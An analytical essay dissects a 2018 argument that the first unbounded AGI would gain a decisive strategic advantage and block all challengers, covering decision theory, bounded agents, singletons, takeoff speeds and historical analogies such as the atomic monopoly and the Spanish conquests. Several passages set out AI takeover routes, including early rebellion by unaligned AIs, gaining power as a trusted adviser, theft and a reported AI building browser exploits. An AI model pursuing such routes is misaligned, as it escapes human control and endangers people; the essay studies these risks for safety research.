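# Would the first unbounded AGI gain decisive control and prevent any challenger, and would its decision theory then matter?

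## The 2018 exchange and the argument in five premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as people across nearly all cognitive work. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Much of the research on making either safe is about alignment, the problem of building a system that pursues the goals its makers, or people in general, would want it to pursue. The system also needs a method for turning its goals and beliefs into a choice, which alignment in this sense does not specify. Decision theory is the study of such methods.

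An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best. An agent that follows logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories, chooses as if it were setting the output of its own decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. CDT and LDT agree on most everyday choices and differ mainly when others can predict the agent well. Such prediction is easy to imagine for software, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it to see what it chooses.

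An AI may also be able to rewrite its own program. This self-modification is like building a successor and then switching oneself off. The AI may end up with a different method from the one it started with, although it uses the old method to choose the new one.

In 2018 Michael Cohen and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Facebook about whether an aligned superintelligence that starts out with causal decision theory (CDT) would fail. Cohen's last argument was that if the first AGI is unbounded, it will gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from ever making anything able to challenge it. In that case, it hardly matters how badly it would have done against a cleverer bargainer, because it will never meet one.

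Yudkowsky is one of the founding researchers of AGI alignment, according to Hachette Book Group's author page *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Cohen is very probably the University of Oxford researcher whose Future of Life Institute profile, *Michael Cohen*, lists the design of safe advanced agents as a research interest.

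### How the text survives

Wei Dai later copied the Facebook discussion into a thread on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate on AI alignment took place. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* introduces Dai as a computer engineer who has long worked on cryptography, AI safety and decision theory. The copy gives the year and the speakers' names, and keeps the label "EDIT" on a passage that Cohen added afterwards.

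Eli Tyre had opened the thread by asking why the early Singularity Institute treated decision theory as an important part of building a Friendly AI (the older name for an aligned one). Dai had recently described the worry that building AGI before completely solving decision theory could lead to catastrophe, because the AI might give in to threats from agents it can never interact with, lose races to make binding commitments, or fail to cooperate with other AIs. This surprised Tyre, because the institute had expected to start from a "seed AI", a first system with many flawed parts that would inspect itself and replace those parts with better ones. Tyre asked why it would not repair its decision theory too.

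Dai retrieved the 2018 discussion because Cohen had asked Yudkowsky nearly the same question in it. Dai also quoted a separate remark from that year, in which Yudkowsky said that decision theory has several stable end points. On this view, an AI that starts with CDT and improves itself settles on something other than LDT, so self-improvement will not supply some features its makers may want.

The thread also quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who gives a different account of the motive for the work. CDT and its older rival, evidential decision theory, both recommend strange and inconsistent behavior in some cases, and Bensinger took this as a sign of large holes in our understanding of what decision-making is. He says this was the main reason for the work, not a fear that somebody would build CDT into an AI. If so, much of the case for the research holds even if a CDT agent would do fine in practice.

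### What Cohen and Yudkowsky said

Cohen opened by putting the probability of an "existential win" above 99%, given an aligned superintelligence that follows CDT. Cohen did not define the phrase, but it mirrors "existential catastrophe" and most naturally means an outcome in which humanity's long-term future is secure. The estimate is conditional on alignment, so one can accept it and still think that people will probably fail at alignment. Cohen shared MIRI's outlook on nearly every other point, and so asked for an explanation, or a link to one, of why an aligned causal decision theorist should fail.

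Cohen also anticipated the reply that a CDT agent free to change itself would soon stop being one. This did not trouble Cohen, who was willing to trust whatever successor the aligned agent chose to hand power to.

In reply, Yudkowsky described a different kind of first AGI. In his view, it should carry out a limited task that makes correspondingly modest demands on its alignment, and that task should prevent the next AGI, an unaligned one that somebody builds three months later, from destroying the world. A CDT agent might plausibly be good enough for this if it thought only about a bounded range of things close to it in space, time and probability. It also must not be superintelligent across all domains or free to modify itself, because self-modification could let it remove the other restrictions.

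Without those limits, Yudkowsky argued, an LDT agent could take "all of a CDT agent's marbles", or at least nearly all the gains from any trade between them, by being predictably unwilling to accept anything less. He concluded that CDT is unsuitable for ambitious alignment projects such as coherent extrapolated volition, his own earlier proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. He added that nobody should attempt such a project with a first AGI anyway. The two agreed that a limited first system running CDT was acceptable, but disagreed about an unlimited one.

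Cohen asked about an unbounded agent that can modify itself freely before any other AGI exists. Could it not work through all of Yudkowsky's reasoning and replace itself with something unexploitable before any frightening adversary appears?

Yudkowsky said no. He argued that a CDT agent would pass its weakness on to its descendants, because it would use CDT to choose its successor. An LDT agent could exploit that successor, which he called Son-of-CDT, as easily as the parent. Cohen objected that any agent created after a CDT agent has existed might be partly a result of that agent's actions, and he could not see how an LDT agent would decide which of them to treat as the offspring. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, about as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen thought it could be almost anything, depending on which adversaries the CDT agent expected to meet, and they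 did not settle the disagreement.

Yudkowsky also argued that even people who intend to build a limited AGI on CDT should understand LDT first, because studying LDT would help them see which restrictions the limited system needs. Programmers, he said, should likewise understand the theory a step beyond the program they actually write. His example was mergesort and quicksort, two standard ways of sorting a list. He would trust a programmer who understood quicksort but chose mergesort because it was easier to debug much more than one who chose mergesort because it was the most advanced method they could grasp.

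Cohen then offered a "separate sufficient objection", arguing that the first unbounded AGI will gain a decisive advantage and use it to ensure that "nothing that can challenge it ever gets made". The later edit extended the point to bounded AGI, which meets the standard for an existential win only if it too can ensure that no challenger ever appears. Cohen concluded that once people know how to bring that about, giving the AGI a decision theory other than CDT has no added benefit.

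Nobody in the copied discussion replied to Cohen's objection. Christopher Leong asked what LDT was and whether a paper showed how the exploitation would work, and Yudkowsky pointed to a page on logical decision theories. Linda Linsefors observed that an LDT agent would have to know the history of the agent in front of it, and that a CDT agent's successor could try to hide that history. Both comments concern the earlier dispute. The lack of a reply is not evidence that Yudkowsky accepted the objection. His opening scenario, in which a second AGI arrives after three months, already implies some disagreement about how secure an early lead is.

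### What Cohen wanted to follow from it

Cohen's interest was practical. Few people worked on alignment theory at the time, and work on decision theory took them away from other problems. MIRI had chosen this sort of work deliberately. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record kept by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI on its own, so MIRI's mission was to do it. The strategy was to bring together people able to map the theoretical problems along the way, and to find the money to pay them. Under that strategy, working on a problem that turned out to be unnecessary would waste both the researchers' time and the money raised to pay them.

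Cohen named three problems that deserved the effort more. Ontology identification is the problem of keeping a goal tied to the right things when the AI's model of the world changes. If programmers define a goal in terms of carbon atoms, and the AI later arrives at a physics in which atoms are not basic, something has to determine what the goal now refers to. Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent can learn about a world it is part of. Standard mathematical models of learning place the learner outside the world, where it receives data through a channel that nothing in the world can damage or alter, but no real machine is in that position.

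The problem of "generalizable environmental goals" is how to make an AI care about the state of the world itself, in new situations as well as familiar ones, when it receives only data about the world. The Future of Life Institute profile shows why Cohen would rank this problem high. It includes a warning that, without special design choices, an advanced agent planning over the long term is likely to interfere with the physical system that supplies the observations it treats as informative about its goal, and that this would probably cause the extinction of biological life.

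Cohen's test for all of these problems was whether people could plausibly build an aligned AGI without solving them. Cohen would have been surprised if they could do so without solving these three, but thought they almost certainly could without solving decision theory. This is a sensible way to rank problems, but it counts only the benefit of putting a better decision theory into the machine. Yudkowsky's remark about sorting algorithms concerns the benefit to the machine's designers, which Cohen's objection does not address.

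### Why the objection concedes so much

Cohen introduced the objection with the caveat that resting the whole case on it would be "a good deal of capitulation". Cohen did not explain the remark, but the likely reason is that the objection gives up the opening claim for the sake of argument. That claim was that an aligned CDT agent is in good shape because it, or the successor it chooses, can look after itself. In the separate objection, Cohen grants that perhaps every descendant of a CDT agent would lose nearly everything to an LDT agent of similar power, and replies only that no such LDT agent will ever exist.

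That makes the argument depend on strategy rather than decision theory. The claim is now that CDT is good enough for an agent without rivals, so anyone who doubts that the agent will have no rivals is left with Yudkowsky's conclusion. The case is also more fragile, because the successor is safe only while it has no rivals, whereas one that nobody could exploit would be safe however many other AGIs existed.

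### The five premises

Cohen's objection is three sentences long, including the edit, and contains at least five claims that can each be false independently of the others. A "challenger" here is any later agent able to defeat the first AGI or extract concessions from it.

1. The first AGI gets far ahead of everyone else.
2. That lead gives it control over all rivals.
3. It uses the control to stop every challenger, permanently.
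4. A bounded AGI counts as a success only if it can ensure the same.
5. Where no challenger is possible, a decision theory better than CDT gains nothing.

Premises 1 to 3 spell out what Cohen predicted for an unbounded AGI, roughly one with no limit on what it thinks about, how much it wants or what it turns itself into. The prediction requires all three to be true, so its probability can be much lower than that of each step. If a reader gives premise 1 a probability of 80%, premise 2 80% if premise 1 is true, and premise 3 80% if both are true, the probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. For that to reach 99%, each step would need about 99.7%. It would be unfair to hold Cohen to that figure, since the opening claim of over 99% came before the objection and rested mainly on trust in the agent's successor. But a reader who agrees with Yudkowsky about the successor has only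 these three premises to rely on, and would need to be very sure of each to come close to Cohen's confidence.

Premise 4 sets a standard for success rather than making a prediction, so evidence about leads and rivals cannot refute it. One can still dispute whether the standard is too high, particularly Cohen's word "ever". Yudkowsky's limited AGI has to deal with the unaligned system that arrives three months later. If people could use the time this gives them to build something better, the limited AGI might deserve to count as a success even if it had not stopped challengers permanently.

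The conclusion then depends on premise 5 in both the bounded and unbounded cases. The premise is a truism only if a better decision theory is useful solely for fending off challengers. It looks close to one because the harm Yudkowsky described was done by an LDT agent, and the premise applies only where no such agent can threaten the AGI.

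## What "unbounded" and "decisive strategic advantage" mean

Cohen predicted that an unbounded first AGI would secure a "decisive advantage", but defined neither term, and Yudkowsky did not ask for definitions. Each term has several meanings in writing about AI, and the prediction is far more plausible under some than others.

### Five ways to be bounded

An agent can be bounded in at least five respects:

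1. It may have a task that it can finish. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a limited part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. Filling one cauldron with water looks like a task. Making as many paperclips as possible is not one, because every further paperclip counts, wherever and whenever the AI makes it.
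2. It may have a limited range of thought, and consider only what is near it in space and time, or reasonably probable, or within certain subjects. An example is an AI that designs vaccines and never models the minds of the people around it.
3. It may have a utility function with a ceiling. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how well it meets the agent's goals. An agent that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not can never score more than 1.
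4. It may lack the freedom to modify itself. An AI is bounded in this way if engineers must approve every change to its code and every new agent it builds.
5. It may have limited capability or computing power, like a program that runs on a single rack of computers, or one that is brilliant at chemistry and poor at persuasion.

Yudkowsky's conditions for a first AGI cover every item on this list except the ceiling on utility.

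Cohen first used "unbounded" in a question about an agent that was "freely self-modifying and unbounded". Cohen listed self-modification separately, so "unbounded" there probably meant free of Yudkowsky's other limits. In the later objection Cohen wrote only "unbounded", but seems to have meant the same agent, with no limits on its thinking, its aims or its freedom to change itself. Cohen cannot have meant unlimited computing power, which no physical machine has.

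An agent can therefore be bounded in one respect and unbounded in another. A program running on an old laptop might aim to fill the galaxy with paperclips, but it would be unlikely to gain control of anything. Yudkowsky's first AGI is nearly the opposite, because its aims end with a single task but it needs great ability in at least one field to be able to prevent an unaligned AGI from destroying the world. A bounded task also doesn't imply close supervision. The term "task AI" also covers an autonomous agent that stops once its work is good enough, although one commenter on Arbital's entry at first thought it meant a system that does not act on its own.

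### Why a ceiling on utility limits so little

A ceiling on utility is a weaker restriction than it seems, and Arbital's entry uses the cauldron from Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* to show why. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill the cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until it has flooded the workshop. Suppose the broomstick is an agent whose utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. This goal concerns a small region, ends at a known time, and has a maximum score that a few buckets of water should achieve.

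The trouble comes from uncertainty. An agent that maximizes expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the plan with the highest total. In this case the sum is:

expected utility = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full)

The broomstick therefore acts to maximize the probability that the cauldron is full, which never quite reaches 1 because its camera may be faulty or its memory of the last bucket may be wrong. Another bucket might raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, and a further precaution might raise it to 0.99999. There is always a slightly better plan that takes more effort, so the agent uses all the effort it can, even though its utility is bounded.

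One remedy is to make the agent a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with an expected utility of at least 0.95. A satisficer can fill the cauldron and stop. However, it can also flood the workshop, or fill the cauldron and destroy the world after one o'clock, because those plans pass the same test. Arbital's entry therefore also requires limits on effort and side effects. It warns that each part of the program needs checking, because an agent with a bounded goal contains a process with an unbounded one if some component tries to improve the use of memory "as far as possible".

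A ceiling on utility changes how an agent treats unlikely gambles. An agent with a 95% chance of scoring its maximum of 1 would decline a bid for control of the world that has a 1% chance of success and leaves it with nothing if it fails, because the bid's expected utility is at most 0.01. If instead the agent's utility rises in proportion to its resources, with no ceiling, and the world contains a million times what it has now, the same bid has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 times its current utility, so it accepts. For Cohen's prediction, this means an agent without a ceiling is more likely to attempt a risky takeover, but an agent with one may still attempt a takeover that is nearly sure to work, if that slightly raises its chance of achieving its goal.

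The other limits may also be hard to impose. Arbital's *Limited AGI* gives two reasons. More resources and more ability help with almost any goal, so the pressure to acquire them can arise in many parts of a system, and designers would have to counter it in all of them. And a general intelligence has no separate modules for cars and planes that designers could set to different strengths, because it derives both skills from the same general machinery. Such limits are attractive because a system that never looks for dangerous plans does not have to judge them correctly. But a limit on thought is useful only while it lasts, which is why Yudkowsky added the ban on free self-modification.

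### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Cohen's "decisive advantage" is almost certainly short for "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Money, allies, a secure location and skill at persuasion can all contribute, because the definition covers more than technology.

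According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, world domination may be a much higher standard than the ability to destroy, and may even require safety from all existing and future attacks. If an agent has a decisive strategic advantage only when nobody could ever attack it successfully, the permanence in premise 3 follows almost automatically from premise 2, but premise 2 becomes much harder to establish. Bostrom's definition does not include this condition, and he asks separately what a leader would do with the advantage. It is clearer to follow him and use the term for a position at one moment.

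The resulting world order might be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. By his definition, a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

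The term "singleton" covers much more than a world government in the ordinary sense. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. A moral code could also qualify if its followers favored each other and punished violations so reliably that everybody had reason to join. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

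A decisive strategic advantage therefore belongs to one agent, whereas "singleton" describes how the whole world is organized. Either can exist without the other. An agent with a decisive advantage might decline to use it, and countries could form a singleton by treaty even if none of them could dominate the rest. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His claim is much weaker than Cohen's because it leaves open whether the first AGI will create the singleton and whether that will happen soon.

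### Lesser advantages

A first-mover advantage is weaker than a decisive strategic advantage. It is any benefit of arriving first, and it may be small or brief. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* uses the term for a "wonder weapon" from superintelligence that could override cyber defenses and disable an enemy's command systems. Even that weapon would give its owner a lasting advantage only if rivals failed to copy it or find a defense.

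A decisive military advantage is the ability to win a war. People who favor an AI race between the United States and China often use similar phrases. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes "robust military superiority" from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and "decisive economic and military advantage" from the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Mateusz treats both as equivalent to Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", since the aim is for American values to dominate the future.

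Yet Mateusz's own examples show that a much stronger power can fail to gain control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and Mateusz counts all three interventions as failures. The gap in power is even larger between industrial countries and the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who live with stone-age technology and have violently repelled attempts at contact. Mateusz concludes that being much more powerful may not be enough to impose one's will on others without causing morally unacceptable harm.

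Bostrom's definition does not include the last condition. A modern navy could easily conquer North Sentinel if its government did not care how many islanders died, and governments have little to gain from doing so, as Mateusz partly acknowledges. So the island is weak evidence about what a ruthless AGI could do. It is better evidence about an aligned AGI, which would care about the deaths, and Cohen's original claim was about an aligned AGI.

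Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposed a weaker category, the "major strategic advantage". An AI has one if its technology and other strengths are enough to threaten the world with a catastrophe, meaning serious damage to human well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths. An AI that wrecked civilization and was destroyed in the process would have had a major advantage without ever having a decisive one.

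An AI does not need superintelligence to gain a major advantage. Sotala names biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as capabilities that could each be enough, and points out that a person with ordinary human intelligence and authority over a large nuclear arsenal can already start a world war. Several AIs could hold a major advantage at the same time. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many developers build unaligned AIs of moderate ability, and each one rebels early, despite poor odds, because it expects a more capable rival to appear if it waits. They do enormous damage before people contain them, but none of them controls the world. An AGI in that position would not meet the conditions of Cohen's argument, which requires the power to prevent challengers as well as to do harm.

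### Stopping challengers without ruling

Cohen's conclusion requires that nothing able to challenge the first AGI ever comes into existence, not that the AGI runs the world. An agency could enforce that while leaving nearly everything else alone. The Future of Life Institute's *Summary of 12 AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a guide to the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, includes a "Gatekeeper" scenario in which a superintelligence's goal is to interfere as little as necessary while preventing the creation of another superintelligence. Bostrom described a similar machine in 2005, one that acts only as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions and is almost undetectable in daily life.

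A gatekeeper would need little of a singleton's second power. It could leave taxes, borders and laws to human governments, provided none built a rival. It could also permit other AGIs, as long as they stayed too weak to threaten it.

An AGI might also stop its challengers before it could conquer anybody, if it can interfere with their AI development when its own advantage is just starting to grow. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a country with a large enough lead in AI could use it to interfere with its adversaries' AI development, and could build up a decisive economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

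But even a gatekeeper's modest aim may take immense power. Some governments would defend their AI projects by force, and a gatekeeper has to overcome them or persuade them to stop. It also has to survive threats other than rival AGIs, since states with nuclear weapons could attack the data centers it runs on. A gatekeeper therefore needs most of a singleton's first power even if it never uses the second.

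Challengers include any later agent that can extract concessions from the first AGI, which raises the requirement further. Suppose a second AGI could never win a war against the first but could credibly threaten to release a disease that would kill ten million people. That is a major strategic advantage in Sotala's sense. An aligned AGI would care about those people and might make concessions to save them, so the second AGI would be a challenger. To have no challengers, an aligned AGI would have to prevent others from acquiring even a major advantage, or otherwise make itself immune to such threats.

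### The atomic monopoly

The United States built an atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union did so in 1949. Bostrom puts the gap at roughly 49 months, about sixteen times the three months Yudkowsky allowed between the first AGI and the next. Bostrom suggests that with this lead, the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or could have obtained one.

There is a strong case that the American nuclear monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had only a few bombs at first and no long-range missiles, so its bombers would have had to get through Soviet air defenses. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so it might well have fought on after losing several cities and overrun the rest of Europe. The United States might still have won if it had expanded its arsenal as fast as possible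 and struck before 1949, so it could perhaps have built up a decisive advantage even though it did not clearly have one.

Bostrom considers two ways in which the United States might have turned its nuclear monopoly into a singleton. It could have expanded its arsenal and threatened to bomb the industry behind any other country's nuclear program, carrying out the threat if necessary. The mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell supported versions of this approach. The United States could instead have used its arsenal to bargain for a stronger United Nations with no vetoes and a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

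The United States tried a mild form of the second approach in 1946 with the Baruch plan. An international agency under the United Nations would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because the other members could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union.

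Both the bombing threats and the Baruch plan could have served the narrow aim of stopping challengers. The Baruch agency would have prevented any country from building its own bomb while leaving each free to run its own economy. It would have been close to a gatekeeper, though it would have depended on countries' consent. The United States neither forced nor persuaded the Soviet Union to stop, and the Soviets built their own bomb.

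The episode shows that a country can have an enormously powerful weapon years before anyone else and still end up facing an equal. It does not refute Cohen's prediction, because an AGI might use its advantage where the United States declined to, and might gain a far larger advantage in the same time.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the usual example on the other side. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521, and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire in the 1530s, each starting with a few hundred Spaniards against an empire of millions. Since it happened twice, luck alone probably doesn't explain it. The Modern War Institute quotes a recent report that compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

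Spanish technology only partly explains the conquests. Smallpox and other European diseases killed enormous numbers of people who had no immunity to them. Local enemies of the Aztecs joined Cortés in large numbers, many mistakenly believing they would benefit from the new order, so his army was many times larger than the group that had landed with him. Cortés and Pizarro also each took the local ruler hostage, which paralyzed governments that depended on one person.

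How much this matters depends on what the example is meant to prove. Bostrom's definition covers "technological and other advantages", so immunity to disease and skill at making alliances both count. An AGI could use similar methods, for instance by becoming the trusted adviser of one side in a war between human factions and ending up in charge afterwards. But the example does not show that better technology is enough by itself. The Spaniards also did not plan the epidemics, and an AGI could not count on similar luck.

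The conquests were also decisive only in one place, because Spain's guns, horses and steel gave it no comparable power over France or the Ottoman Empire, which had them too. An advantage depends on what the opponents have. The EA Forum's entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Sotala observes that the better the world's defenses against disease are, the more skill in biological warfare an AI would need to be dangerous.

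No fixed level of ability gives an AGI a decisive advantage, because the advantage also depends on what its rivals can do. An AGI that can break into any computer system defended by people may fail against one defended by an AI only slightly less capable than itself.

### Holding, using and keeping an advantage

In both historical cases, having an advantage, using it and keeping it were separate matters. The United States may have had an advantage but did not use it to gain control, and its monopoly ended within about four years. Spain used its advantage at once and kept Mexico for three centuries, until an independence movement inside the colony ended its rule in 1821.

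*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how AI could change the balance of power between countries, links the first two more closely. It argues that several groups are unlikely to hold a decisive strategic advantage at different times without using it to entrench their influence over the future. The atomic monopoly tests this claim, and counts against it, only if the United States really had such an advantage. Because it is uncertain whether it did, the episode is limited as evidence about an AGI.

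In Cohen's argument, premise 2 is about having the advantage, while premise 3 is about using and keeping it. Keeping it is the most demanding part because of the word "ever". Three hundred years of control would be a great success for an empire, but it would not be enough for an AGI that had to prevent challengers permanently. Mexico's independence also shows that threats can come from inside. Bostrom thought a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to prevent internal challenges. No empire has had such technologies, so history offers little evidence about whether they would work.

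## Whether the first AGI would get far enough ahead

Cohen's first premise is that the first AGI gets far ahead of everyone else. Whether it does depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far above it (the "takeoff"), compared with how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. If takeoff lasts a week and the second project is three months behind, the leader will have a superintelligence before its rival has an AGI. If takeoff lasts ten years, both projects will go through nearly all of it together, and a three-month lead may never matter much.

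In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the leading project's likely head start. According to KatjaGrace's (2014) summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 7*, leading technology projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of their closest competitors. A takeoff of days or weeks would therefore probably leave one project far ahead, while a takeoff of decades probably would not.

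### How a short lead becomes a large one

Suppose an AI's capability, meaning roughly the amount of useful work it can do on given hardware, doubles every T months. Suppose also that the second project follows the same path three months behind, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(3/T):

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in three months | Leader's advantage |
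|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.25 | about 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 0.5 | about 1.4 times |
| 2 months | 1.5 | about 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 3 | 8 times |
| 0.25 months (about a week) | 12 | 4,096 times |

The lead in time is the same in every row. A rival could make up a 1.2-fold advantage with more hardware, but no rival could buy 4,096 times as much.

Bostrom expected the doubling time to fall during takeoff, because the AI would do more and more of the work of improving itself. The leader would reach the period of fast growth first. So even if the second project began its takeoff before the first had finished, it might still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence.

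The formula assumes that the follower stays three months behind, but the real gap could shrink or grow. The follower might copy the leader's ideas, or a government might take the leader's gains. Bostrom thought that even a group watching the leader closely could need months to switch to the leader's approach. One commenter on KatjaGrace's post doubted this, arguing that a group that had obtained the leader's code could run it. Another answered that the group might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might be specific to the leader's hardware.

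KatjaGrace raised a more basic problem with the formula. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which an AI's improvement comes mainly from its own work. Before then, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A leader can therefore expect to pull away only after crossover.

### Local or shared growth

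The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question from 2008 onward. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it got far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected growth to be spread over many projects that trade with and copy each other. Katja Grace reports that Hanson saw the dispute as being about "architectural" innovations, which are changes to a system's overall design that have a very large effect. In his nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson had never seen one architecture do hugely better than other reasonable choices, and he thought getting many details right mattered far more. Many teams can work out details in parallel, so if Hanson is right, no single project is likely to jump far ahead.

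Hanson made this remark some twenty years after leaving AI research, and the transformer, the design behind modern language models, may be an architecture that did make a huge difference. But it did not give its inventors at Google a lasting lead. They published it in 2017, and OpenAI and many others built on it. Cohen's premise requires a large discovery that stays with the project that made it.

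In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that anyone who thinks AI will give one group a decisive advantage has to explain why AI would not spread the way technologies usually do. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is big enough to make up for its size. It usually sells or leases its technology, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. Countries at war have a reason to keep technology from the enemy, but Christiano expected them to share it within coalitions until only a handful of factions were left.

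Gradual progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2023 forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is continuous. AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. A three-month lead would be about a sixteenth of those four years. That is more than enough to make money, but probably too little for the leader to complete the transition before its rivals have started it.

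### The 10,000-fold estimate

Christiano also estimated that a small project with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this was conceivable but unlikely.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, puts world output at about $100 trillion a year. If the team's work starts out worth $1 billion a year, it would take a 100,000-fold gain to match that. A 10,000-fold gain would bring it to $10 trillion a year, a tenth of world output. Christiano acknowledged that this would give the team only a modest share, and noted that with a 1,000-fold gain the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

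A factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings. For a three-month lead to give that advantage, the leader's capability would have to double about once a week. If it doubled once a month, the leader would need to be more than thirteen months ahead. These estimates favor the leader by assuming that productivity grows as fast as capability, when even a brilliant AI may have to wait for factories and laboratories.

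The estimate also depends on the budget. A team that spends $100 billion a year needs only a 100-fold gain to reach $10 trillion. That is about 6.6 doublings, which takes about three months if capability doubles every two weeks, so a three-month lead would be roughly enough. A $100 billion project is far easier to imagine than it was in 2014, since worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was roughly $410 billion a year in late 2025, by Sytsma's figures.

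The commenter diegocaleiro thought Christiano set the bar for domination too high. A project could dominate the world without outproducing it, and might only need to overpower a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. An AI that stole wealth faster than the world economy created it would also eventually own most of the world's wealth.

Christiano replied that the AI would have to be better at theft than everybody else. He thought AI looked more suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in equipment and people. He thought others were much more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious consequences. He granted that a sophisticated AI might do well against a completely unprepared world, but he expected people to have prepared by the time human-level AI looked close.

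Some skills useful for theft have since become cheap. *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported on a controlled test of an AI called GLM 5.3 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The AI studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. This weakens Christiano's point about the cost of conflict, at least for computer crime. But GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so this skill gives no single project an advantage.

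Christiano thought the most realistic route to a decisive advantage was an abrupt change in what resources are valuable. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became most of what was valuable in the world, a company could go from holding 0.01% of the world's resources to holding 90%. The change would have to be both fast and unexpected, since otherwise investors and governments would buy up the resource beforehand. By late 2026 they were already buying it. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. Investors may still undervalue the ability to do AI research, but its value would no longer come as a complete surprise.

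### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake in it

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

The argument starts from military history. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. He expressed this gap in Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. He also noted that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

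If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a thirty-year lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years. Kokotajlo thought that technology projects often have leads of about that length, and that an AI company could keep one. It could keep its discoveries secret while still using everything others published, and fund itself for several years with money from investors, a parent company or a government. He did not expect spying and leaking to speed up nearly as much as research. He noted that the Soviet Union was still four years behind in building an atomic bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project.

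Each step is open to question. The German army of 1939 needed more fuel and supplies than the world of 1910 could have provided, so its Elo rating would have fallen quickly. Kokotajlo also imagined a one-year lead shrinking to six months, which he compared to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But six months of progress at 10 to 100 times the speed equals only 5 to 50 years, so the lead would meet his thirty-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

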